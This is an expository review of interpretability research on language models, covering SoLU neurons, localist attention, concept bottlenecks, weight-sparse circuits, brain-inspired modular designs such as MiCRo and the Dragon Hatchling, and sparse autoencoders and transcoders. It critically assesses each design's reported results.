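In a transformer's feed-forward blocks, each neuron usually applies a function such as GeLU to its own input, whatever the other neurons are doing. At Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced GeLU with a function that makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature therefore keeps nearly all its strength if it is in a single neuron, but loses most of it if it is spread over four. This favors giving a feature its own neuron during training, but nobody decides in advance which neuron it gets.

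To measure interpretability, members of the team spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 snippets of text that activated it strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% without the change to about 60% with it. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the share rose from 33% to 42%. The team checked 60 neurons from each model, so this last difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance.

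On its own, SoLU made models perform like ones 30 to 50% smaller. The team recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step that rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. But rescaling also amplifies the weak, spread-out patterns that SoLU suppresses. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the network uses those patterns to keep some features in superposition, where they may be harder to find than before. The team later became more pessimistic about its measure, because a neuron with one clear meaning when strongly active can have others when weakly active.

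The 60% figure covers only the label test. In a one-layer model, the team could also check neurons' roles, because each neuron affects the next token's scores almost directly. One neuron responded to base64, which encodes data as random-looking letters and digits. It raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words, as expected from its label.

Some of the meanings that emerged don't fit a vocabulary with one node per word. Three neurons in a larger model responded to "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and none responded to the English verb. BriLLM would send all four uses through the same node. Which meanings are useful also seems to depend on the model's size, since a neuron for hexadecimal text in a small model appeared to split into neurons for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger one.

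### A dial for locality

Diederich (2025), in *Localist LLMs A Mathematical Framework for Dynamic Locality Control*, wants designers to control how local a transformer is. The control acts on attention. For each token, an attention head compares a query with a key from every position in the text, and a softmax turns the matches into shares of attention. Diederich divides the positions into blocks, which should correspond to categories such as diseases or treatments, and adds a penalty to the training loss. Leaving out a smaller term, it is

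$$\sum_h \sum_i \alpha_i^{(h)}\left(\lVert W_{Q,i}^{(h)}\rVert + \lVert W_{K,i}^{(h)}\rVert\right)$$

The two norms measure the size of the query and key weights that head $h$ uses for block $i$. The larger $\alpha$ is, the harder training pushes those weights towards zero. A high $\alpha$ should leave each head with a single block, and a low $\alpha$ gives an ordinary transformer.

Diederich proves that the weights outside one block vanish when $\alpha$ exceeds a certain threshold. For a text of $N$ positions, the share of attention on other blocks is at most $Ne^{-\delta/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the softmax favours the best match. With the suggested localist values ($\delta = 2$, $\tau = 0.1$) and 64 positions, this bound is about one ten-millionth.

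However, the theorem assumes that keys in the right block already score higher than keys in every other block by a margin $\delta$. If this margin is wide enough, the softmax sends nearly all the attention to the right block even without a penalty. The proof doesn't address the hard part, which is getting a network to have such a margin for meaningful categories. It's also unclear how to apply the penalty, because it needs separate weights for each block of positions and a standard transformer uses the same query and key matrices at every position.

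*AILA First Experiments with Localist Language Models* (Diederich, 2025) tested the idea on a two-layer transformer with about 23 million parameters, trained on about 2.1 million tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each block in this experiment was a window of five consecutive positions, whatever words they held, rather than a concept.

The main measure of interpretability was the entropy of attention, $-\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$, where $a_j$ is the share that goes to position $j$. Two to the power of the entropy gives the number of positions that would produce the same value if they shared the attention equally, as in the last column:

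| Locality setting | Next-word accuracy | Perplexity | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (distributed) | 84.1% | 4.66 | 7.18 | 145 |
| 0.4 | 84.9% | 4.67 | 7.17 | 144 |
| 0.6 | 84.7% | 4.65 | 7.14 | 141 |
| 0.8 | 76.6% | 9.81 | 7.01 | 129 |
| 1 (localist) | 79.4% | 8.51 | 5.36 | 41 |

Diederich recommends 0.6 as the best compromise, but a head that spreads its attention over 141 positions is no easier to interpret than one that spreads it over 145, and the difference in accuracy is within the variation between training runs. Attention narrows substantially only at the fully localist setting, where accuracy is about five percentage points lower.

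A second measure, pointer fidelity, is supposed to be the share of attention on positions picked out by a rule, so it should lie between 0 and 1. The reported values range from 1.07 to 5.40 because the calculation weights each position by how much attention it receives. Concentrated attention can therefore raise the score whether or not the favoured positions mean anything.

An accuracy of 84% on Wikipedia articles looks far too high for such a small model. A model that predicts the next word should attend only to the text so far, which in a sample of 200 tokens limits the average attention entropy to at most 6.2 bits. Four of the five settings exceed that. If the model could also attend to later positions during training, it could have seen the words it was supposed to predict. There may be another explanation, but until someone finds it, the table is weak evidence about how much locality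 hurts performance.

Much of the rest is still untested. Diederich says users could turn the dial without retraining, but the accuracies come from models trained separately at each setting. The experiment used fixed windows, so it could not test Diederich's proposal to recruit new blocks, and even whole specialised language models, as needed. It also did not measure whether people found the localist models easier to understand, which Diederich calls the ultimate test.

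### Predictions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The researchers had ChatGPT propose 248 concepts, used a second program to score how well each concept matched each review, and trained one neuron per concept to reproduce the scores. The model's prediction is a weighted sum of these neurons' activations. It classified 98.1% of reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary fine-tuned model, and the two were also within one percentage point of each other on three other datasets.

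Because the last step is a sum, an observer can see exactly how much each concept contributed and remove that contribution. When the team switched off the "overpriced" neuron, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 2,162 of them, or 79%, as complaining about prices. It may have missed complaints in the other 564, or the neuron may have responded to something besides price.

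The second possibility, known as leakage, is that a named unit carries information its name doesn't cover. A neuron's activation is a number rather than a yes or no, so it can carry extra information. For example, an "overpriced" neuron could be at 5.1 for expensive restaurants with good food and 5.2 for expensive restaurants with bad food, and the final layer could learn to use the difference.

One step in the training by Sun and colleagues makes leakage likely. They correct the concept scores by setting a concept to zero whenever it belongs to a different class from the review. "Overpriced" belongs to the negative class, so a positive review that complains about the price gets a training score of zero for it. The neuron then learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall". This correction raised accuracy by about 3.6 points on average over the four datasets.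 Since it uses the reviews' correct classes to adjust the concept scores, part of the model's accuracy may depend on neurons not quite representing the concepts they are named after.

Human raters gave an average score of 4.12 out of 5 for how well a neuron's name matched the texts that activated it most. They wouldn't necessarily notice if the "overpriced" neuron also tracked the reviewer's general mood, because the texts that activate it most strongly probably do complain about prices.

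Concept bottlenecks are harder to use for generating text, because a short list of concepts can't capture everything a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed an unnamed layer beside the concept neurons and let both affect the prediction. The network could then rely entirely on the unnamed layer, so that the concept neurons detected their concepts accurately but didn't affect the prediction. To discourage this, they trained a classifier to detect the concepts in the unnamed layer while training the layer to make the classifier fail.

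They tested the neurons in two ways, with and without this extra training. One test measured how often the most active concept neuron matched the text. The other set a neuron to a high value and measured how often the model then wrote text of the right kind:

| Dataset and number of concepts | Neuron matches text: without, with | Steering works: without, with |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 | 97%, 96% | 57%, 82% |
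| Yelp reviews, 2 | 98%, 99% | 69%, 95% |
| News stories, 4 | 94%, 94% | 52%, 85% |
| DBpedia, 14 | 99%, 99% | 21%, 76% |

The results on DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, clearly separate a neuron's label from its role. The neurons identified the subject 99% of the time both with and without the extra training, so an observer who checked only the labels couldn't have told the two models apart. But without the extra training, setting a neuron high produced text on its subject only 21% of the time.

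The effect on fluency varied by dataset. The steerable model's Yelp reviews were less predictable to another language model than those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, with a perplexity of 13.0 against 6.6, but its DBpedia text was slightly more predictable. The concepts also explain only a little of what the model writes. For example, an active "sport" neuron doesn't explain why the next word is "goalkeeper" rather than "referee".

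A newer design, *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), learns concept dimensions at several layers of a transformer instead of using a fixed list, and passes summaries of them to the final prediction. An observer can therefore inspect more than one stage near the output, but someone then has to work out what the learned dimensions mean, as with Diederich's recruited blocks.

### Transformers with almost no connections

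In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited a model's connections instead of assigning meanings to its units. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer and fewer over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard to spread one concept over many neurons. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, the big advantage over other ways of thinning out a model's circuits is certainty that no stray connections remain.

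The models learned to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for a circuit, the smallest set of components that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task.

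The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron is active for either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines how the model closes the string. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those outside the circuit. Each connection is one number, while a single edge in BriLLM has 1,056.

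A second circuit tracks whether a list is inside another list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. They also predicted that a stray bracket in a comment would make it close too many. Both predictions held for the full model, and the long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting mistakes on new inputs is much better evidence for an explanation of the circuit than a plausible label. But the circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

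The models also contain a small counterpart to BriLLM, a table with one number for every ordered pair of tokens, or about 4.2 million numbers for a vocabulary of 2,048. Each model adds the last token's entries to its scores for the next token. The team included the table because it is simple to interpret and spares the sparse weights from memorising common pairs. Each entry can be read directly, unlike BriLLM's edges, but the table's contribution depends only on the last token, as in a first-order Markov chain.

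Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability, both to train and to run, and the team thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the number of remaining weights constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but the team hasn't managed to preserve interpretability beyond tens of millions of remaining weights. To get around the computation required, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between them. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became more likely to use the other mark. They call this work preliminary.

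### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. Drori then used the pruning program to search for a circuit that predicts "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, in places where the sentence needs "he" or "she". The program found one with about 30 components and over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 components for the real pronouns. The model had no reason to learn this nonsense rule, so the pruning must have produced the behaviour by removing particular components.

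Another of Drori's tasks used sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A circuit can get the pronoun right by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second, and the rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times on sentences with one name of each gender, and the resulting circuits often used the second rule and failed on nearly all same-gender sentences.

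Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Drori also mostly set removed components to zero, which may be less faithful than freezing them at their average values. The objection also does not apply to the bracket predictions, because OpenAI's team tested them on the full model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided circuits altogether and examined one weight at a time. They removed a weight, found the places in ordinary text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. To test a rule $f$, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

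$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_0}$$

Here $L_0$ is the intact model's loss, $L_{\text{removed}}$ the loss without the weight, and $L_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25%. The rule also had to hold up on ten new samples of text:

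| Model | Surviving weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model (general text) | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful, because they have the same architecture and training text. Limiting the connections made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable description, without anyone assigning meanings. Even in the best model, though, 85% of the surviving weights lacked a reliable description. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so some of those weights may be easy to describe in other terms.

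The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They can still add detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in OpenAI's model looks like a digit detector, but its nine incoming weights have different rules, including separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Names compared with few connections

Nobody has yet tested named units against sparse connections in otherwise identical models. The concept bottlenecks suggest that names alone do little to show an observer what units do, since labels could be accurate even with almost no control over the text. Drori's pair of models suggests that sparse connections help even without names. But sparse connections don't supply labels, and the OpenAI team spent roughly a researcher-day interpreting each circuit. Named units also require far less training than sparse connections. The bottleneck models took about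 as long to train as ordinary fine-tuned ones, partly because they leave most of the network unchanged.

A fair test would train four small models on the same text, one for each combination of dense or sparse weights, with or without named concept neurons. The sparse models would have to be larger so that all four predicted text equally well. Researchers could then ask people to predict the effect of changing a unit, and see whether names or sparse connections improved their predictions more.

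BriLLM would be a good candidate for such an experiment because its nodes are already assigned to words. If training forced 99% of each edge's numbers to zero, the roughly 11,600 numbers behind a choice between two candidates after a ten-token text would fall to about 116, few enough for a person to go through. That person would still have to work out what the 32 numbers in the signal stand for, but each of those would depend on far fewer other numbers.

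## Tests of other brain-inspired language models

BriLLM copies one property of the brain, its supposed fixed places for meanings. Other teams have copied different properties, which can improve a model a lot without making it any easier to interpret. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes two language models, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, whose neurons imitate the brain's spikes (brief pulses with silence in between). Its conclusion lists gains in the efficiency of training and running the models. They match many open transformers after training on less than 2% as much data, because they were converted from models that were already trained. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), on the next version, adds that the smaller model produced its first token over 100 times faster on inputs of 4 million tokens, with a theoretical energy saving of more than 40-fold. However, a neuron that is usually silent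 saves energy regardless of how many things it represents.

Three other designs come with claims about transparency. They copy the brain's economical wiring, its division into specialised networks, and the way its connections strengthen with use.

### A cost on long connections

Long connections are expensive in a brain, because a nerve fibre takes up space, uses energy and delays the signal. In an ordinary artificial network, the distance between two neurons has no meaning. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, gave each neuron a position on a map and made long connections costly. They called the method brain-inspired modular training. Leaving out the neurons' constants, the training loss becomes

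$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between neurons $i$ and $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A weight of 0.5 costs 0.5 over a distance of 1, but 1.5 over a distance of 3. From time to time, the program also swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes. Neurons that work together should end up close together, so that a person can see the network's parts in a drawing.

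This worked well on very small tasks. A network that had to calculate two formulas with no inputs in common split into two separate halves. Another, with only six useful neurons between its inputs and outputs, learned to sort points into two interlocking crescents. The team removed its weights one at a time, watched how the boundary between the crescents moved, and wrote out the whole network as a formula.

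The drawing was less informative on a slightly harder task, in which the network had to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours. It showed that the network had formed three modules, but not how they combine. Liu and colleagues compare the modules to voters in a majority vote. But removing one module cut the accuracy from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one was removed, and in a simple majority vote the other two would usually have been enough. Perhaps each module only narrows down the answer, and the network needs all three to settle it.

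The drawings include every weight, but the lines for weak ones are too thin to see, so a module that looks isolated may still have many weak links to the rest of the network. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers avoid this problem because most of their weights are exactly zero.

Liu and colleagues also tested a two-layer transformer, which had to infer the slope of a line from one example and use it to predict another point. Several neurons correlated with the slope, but none determined it alone. Some pairs of neurons encoded it jointly and nonlinearly. An observer who read one neuron at a time would have missed this joint encoding, even in a network with so few active parts.

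Labels from one training run may not apply to the next. On the addition task, adding noise of about a millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the layout, though most modules stayed in the same positions. BriLLM's fixed labels don't have this problem.

With the penalty, accuracy on recognising handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error rose about eightfold on one of the three formula tasks and about elevenfold on another, though it was still small. Liu and colleagues describe all of these as toy problems and don't know whether the method would work on a large language model.

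### An argument for physical locality

The positions in brain-inspired modular training exist only in software. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman point this out in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (June 2026) and propose building locality into the hardware instead. They argue by analogy and report no experiments.

The analogy is with simpler kinds of machine learning. Decision trees are one example, and another is a model that gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

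$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

An observer can read the contribution of each input separately, because no input changes the effect of another. Seet and colleagues think deep networks lost this property partly because of the chips they run on. Graphics processors can move large amounts of data quickly between distant parts of a network, so designers have little reason to keep the computation local. On hardware that communicates slowly, designers would have to keep the computation local, and each node would have to do more to compensate.

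Language is a hard case for this argument because words change each other's effects, as "river" changes the effect of "bank". A model therefore needs terms for combinations of words as well as for single words. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible triples. Seet and colleagues accept that additive models fall behind on such combinations and expect local designs to compete mainly on smaller datasets.

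Giving each node more to do might also just move the difficulty of interpretation inside the node. Seet and colleagues concede that the brain, their best example of local hardware, isn't interpretable as simple models are. They blame this on a mismatch between the functions neurons compute and those human mathematics describes easily. A more powerful artificial node could have the same problem. They propose discouraging this by penalizing complicated interactions during training, but nobody knows how well a system trained with that penalty would handle language.

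Most of the rest of the paper compares six kinds of hardware, from ordinary chips to molecular machines. The molecular machines rate well for efficiency and for how much each node could do, but engineers are furthest from being able to build them. A cheaper first test would be to simulate slow communication on an ordinary computer and see whether people could predict the network's behaviour any better.

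Seet and colleagues also distinguish control from understanding. Doctors can alter a patient's behaviour by stimulating one part of the brain, even if they can't explain what the neurons there compute. A model with well-separated parts may offer the same kind of control.

### Modules modelled on brain networks

MiCRo, from the Swiss university EPFL, is the most developed attempt to build such parts into a language model. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) call its modules "interpretable and causally meaningful" in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They presented the work at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. In an announcement that the Swiss investment agency GGBA (2026) republished that June, EPFL describes MiCRo as a move away from "black box" AI.

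The team started with an ordinary trained transformer and made four copies of every layer. Each copy is a module, or "expert", with a counterpart in the brain:

- The language module corresponds to regions that respond to language but hardly at all to arithmetic or music.
- The logic module corresponds to a network that becomes more active as problems get harder.
- The social module corresponds to a network for reasoning about other people's beliefs and intentions.
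- The world module corresponds to a network that is active in memory and self-reflection, and in following long stories.

The last match is rather loose, because the world module's training examples include questions about chemistry and spatial puzzles. At every layer, a small network called a router assigns each token to one module.

Copying a layer four times gives four identical modules, so training has to make them different. This took three stages:

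1. The team collected 3,055 questions with step-by-step answers, many of them written by OpenAI's o1 model. Another model, GPT-4o, assigned each sentence of the answers to one of the four modules, and each module trained on its own sentences.
2. The team froze the modules and trained only the routers to choose among them.
3. The whole model trained on about 939,000 general examples, with no labels for the modules.

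The modules stayed specialised through the third stage, although nothing required this. Unlike BriLLM's designers, MiCRo's designers also chose what each named module would be trained on, so its name is much more likely to describe its role.

### What routing and ablation reveal

The routing record shows which module handled each token at each layer. In the version with 1 billion parameters, arithmetic questions went to the logic module and questions about people went to the social module. This was an easy test, because GPT-5 wrote the questions from the same descriptions of the brain networks that GPT-4o had used to write the training labels. A better test used 1,000 six-word sentences that people had rated for a different study. The more a sentence concerned someone's mental state, the more likely the router was to send it to the social module, with a correlation of 0.7.

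AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked whether the modules fit their names, using tests that neuroscientists use to locate networks in a person's brain. These tests compare activity on two kinds of material, such as sentences and lists of non-words, and pick out the units that respond most differently. The test for difficult reasoning mostly picked out units in the logic module. The language test mostly picked out units in the language module in early layers, but in the world module in later ones. The social test was less successful at finding the social module, perhaps because it had only 10 pairs of examples, compared with 240 for language.

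Ablation, or removing modules, gives the best evidence about their roles. The model did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems without the logic module and slightly better without the social module, which suggests that the social module had been interfering. Both results fit the modules' names. Removing the language module caused large drops on most tasks, probably because nearly all tokens pass through it in the early layers. On BBH, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model needed several modules for some groups of tasks.

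Switching modules off can also change the style of an answer. Without the social module, the model's replies became more analytical and less empathetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues illustrate this effect with sample replies, so it is hard to know how reliably it works. The public demonstration *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer* displays the routing and lets users disable modules.

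The division into modules has a modest cost in performance. The team compared MiCRo with an ordinary model and with a model that also had four copies of each layer but no assigned roles. These are averages of the scores on four reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | 1B version | 3B version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 25.4% | 41.3% |
| Four copies, no assigned roles | 22.2% | 37.8% |
| MiCRo | 25.1% | 39.4% |

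Assigning roles recovered nearly all of what the smaller model lost when it was split, and about half of what the larger one lost. But MiCRo stores four copies of every layer, and an ordinary transformer with far fewer weights does at least as well. The team hasn't tested MiCRo above 3 billion parameters. In a variant with fewer weights, where the modules shared their attention, the specialities appeared at 1 billion parameters but not at 1.7 billion or 3 billion.

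MiCRo does fairly well on all four tests at the level of whole modules, but an account at that level explains little. If the model gets 17 × 24 wrong, for example, the routing record might show that the logic module handled the numbers, which would narrow the search to a quarter of the weights in each layer. But each module is a complete transformer layer with its own attention and neurons, and nobody has labelled anything inside it. The choice among four modules provides two bits of information per layer, while a module's output vector can contain thousands of numbers.

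The routing record also omits some of the information that passes between modules. When the logic module processes a token, its attention can draw on every earlier token, including those that the router sent to the social module. A character's feelings in a word problem could therefore affect the arithmetic, even if the record showed that the logic module handled all the arithmetic tokens.

### Synapses as working memory

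In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), who work at the AI company Pathway, look for meaning at a much finer scale. They claim "inherent interpretability" for their design. They say training produces parts with clear meanings that an observer can then find, without anyone assigning those meanings in advance.

The model is a graph of neurons, which the team also calls particles because each one follows the same simple rules and affects the others only through its connections. Some connections are fixed after training, as in any network. Others, the synapses, change while the model reads. They follow the idea, known as Hebbian learning, that a connection grows stronger when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. In simplified form, the model uses two rules:

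$$A_j \leftarrow A_j + X_i\,\sigma_{ij}, \qquad \sigma_{ij} \leftarrow \sigma_{ij} + Y_i X_j$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the strength of the synapse from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, $X$ and $Y$ are the neurons' activity at different steps, and $A_j$ is the input that neuron $j$ collects. Suppose the synapse starts at 0. If neuron $i$ is active at 0.5 and neuron $j$ is then active at 0.8, the second rule raises the synapse to 0.4. If neuron $i$ later becomes active at 1, the first rule passes 0.4 on to neuron $j$. The synapses store which neurons were active together earlier in the text, so they serve as the model's working memory.

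If individual synapses had clear meanings, an observer could read what the model remembers about the context, which BriLLM's labels don't show.

Pathway trained a compressed version of the model. To run efficiently on graphics processors, this version replaces separate connections with a shared broadcast, in which each neuron sends a short message and all neurons receive the same total. A model with about 25 million parameters has 32,768 neurons, and therefore about 1.1 billion possible synapses in each layer. It stores 256 numbers per neuron, or 8.4 million per layer, instead of a value for every synapse. An observer therefore has to calculate the strength of a single synapse from the past activity of the two neurons it connects.

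Kosowski and colleagues tested the design's language ability more carefully than Zhao and colleagues tested BriLLM's. They trained it and a GPT-2-style transformer on the same data, at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and report that it rivals the transformer on language and translation. In the translation test, a variant with extra gates matched the transformer at every size. This is good evidence that a model built on these rules can learn language, although GPT-2's design dates from 2019.

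They also looked for structure in the fixed connections, using five 24-million-parameter models trained from different random starts. In one representative block of 8,192 neurons, they kept only the strongest connections, which left 46,820, or fewer than six per neuron. These formed clusters, unlike the connections in random networks. Liu and colleagues had to penalize long connections to get modules, but here clusters appeared without that penalty. The clusters are unlabeled, however, and finding them doesn't explain what their neurons do.

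The evidence about meaning comes from the synapses. Kosowski and colleagues report that particular synapses grow stronger whenever the model reads or reasons about a particular concept, and that this holds for the same synapses across several prompts. They report units with single meanings even in models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In their more detailed summary, they are a little more cautious than in the abstract, writing that an observer can read the model's memory from single synapses for "some basic features".

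With so many synapses to choose from, a few could match a concept closely by luck. Suppose a researcher compares ten texts that mention a concept with ten that don't, and each synapse is equally likely to be strong or weak after any of them. The chance that a given synapse matches the concept perfectly is 1 in $2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Among 1.1 billion independent synapses, about 1,000 would match perfectly by chance. A match is less likely to be luck if it holds across prompts, especially prompts that weren't used to find the synapse. In an online discussion of *The Dragon Hatchling*, the Pathway team said it planned to release notebooks with the synapse experiments, which would make it easier for others to check whether the matches are luck.

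A synapse that reliably grows stronger when a concept appears passes the label test for that concept. The first rule also makes its immediate role clear, which is to pass activity from one neuron to another. Its effect on the next word is less clear, because the activity then goes through more layers. To test that effect, a researcher could reset the synapse halfway through a text and check whether the model loses information about that concept but keeps everything else.

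The size test is harder to pass. Only about 5% of the neurons are active at a time, even though training includes no penalty to encourage this, so an observer can ignore the rest. But 5% of 32,768 is still about 1,600 neurons, and the 24-million-parameter models use eight layers. Even if every neuron had a clear label, the observer would have to follow about 13,000 activations for each token.

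## Learned features in trained language models

Unlike the designers of brain-inspired models, researchers who interpret trained language models can study the systems people use, but they have to find the units and work out what each one represents.

Researchers looking for learned features often don't start from neurons, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website). If the cause of this mixture is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons, researchers have to look for the features' directions instead. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), disputes this and argues for studying the neurons themselves.

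### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations of a language model, which stays frozen. It takes the list of numbers $x$ from one place in the model. Its encoder turns $x$ into a longer list $f$ of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

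Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, $d_i$. The rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the activation of its feature, plus a constant. Researchers call the whole set of directions a dictionary. It usually has many more directions than $x$ has numbers, so the decoder could rebuild most vectors in many ways. The training loss favours the ones that need little activity:

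$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

Suppose $x$ is (3, 4) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild $x$ exactly from the first two, with activations of 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 5. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the first way and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the single feature. An activation of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss, 0.4975, even though it no longer rebuilds $x$ exactly. The penalty therefore causes some reconstruction error by itself. Some versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

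The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope that meaningful features will emerge, because any one passage involves only a few of the many concepts a model has learned. To name a feature, they collect the passages that activate it most and have a person or a language model describe what those passages share. They then check whether the description predicts where the feature is active in other text.

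To find out what the feature does, they subtract its contribution (ablation) or add more of its direction (steering):

$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_i d_i, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + \alpha d_i$$

If a feature represents riverbanks, ablating it after "river bank" should make "water" less likely, and adding it after "savings bank" should make "water" more likely.

### Rewriting 512 neurons as 4,000 features

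In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. They decomposed the neurons' activity into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. Most of these were not visible when looking at individual neurons.

A human evaluator rated how interpretable features and neurons were without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 14, the median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the evaluator couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In a second test, one language model described each feature or neuron, and another used the description to predict its activity. The predictions were more accurate for features. Artificially changing a feature's activity, called steering, also changed the model's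 text in predictable ways. This is some evidence of what features do in the model, as well as how they can be described.

As with the SoLU neurons, evidence about a feature's role is easiest to get in a one-layer model, because in a deeper model the feature's effect depends on what all the later layers do with it.

### From Dallas to Austin

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model gets from there to the next point. Transcoders are meant to fill this gap. A transcoder reads what goes into a feed-forward block, $x_{\text{in}}$, and learns to predict what comes out, $y$:

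$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x_{\text{in}} + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f + b_d$$

A transcoder replaces a block's neurons with sparse features, so a researcher can follow how features in one layer activate features in the next. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can contribute to the output of every later block as well as its own. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports training cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, with 49,152 features in each of its 12 layers, for a total of 589,824, or 16 for every neuron.

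An attribution graph shows which features led to the model's answer on one prompt. The researchers run the prompt, record the active features and hold the model's attention at its values from that run. With attention fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is its activation multiplied by a constant. If a "Dallas" feature is active at 2 and the constant between it and a "Texas" feature is 0.5, "Dallas" contributes 1 to "Texas". Foerster and colleagues could split a prediction into exact contributions for any text because their whole network was linear. An attribution graph similarly splits a transformer's prediction into contributions, but only for one prompt, and it depends on how well the transcoder imitates the model.

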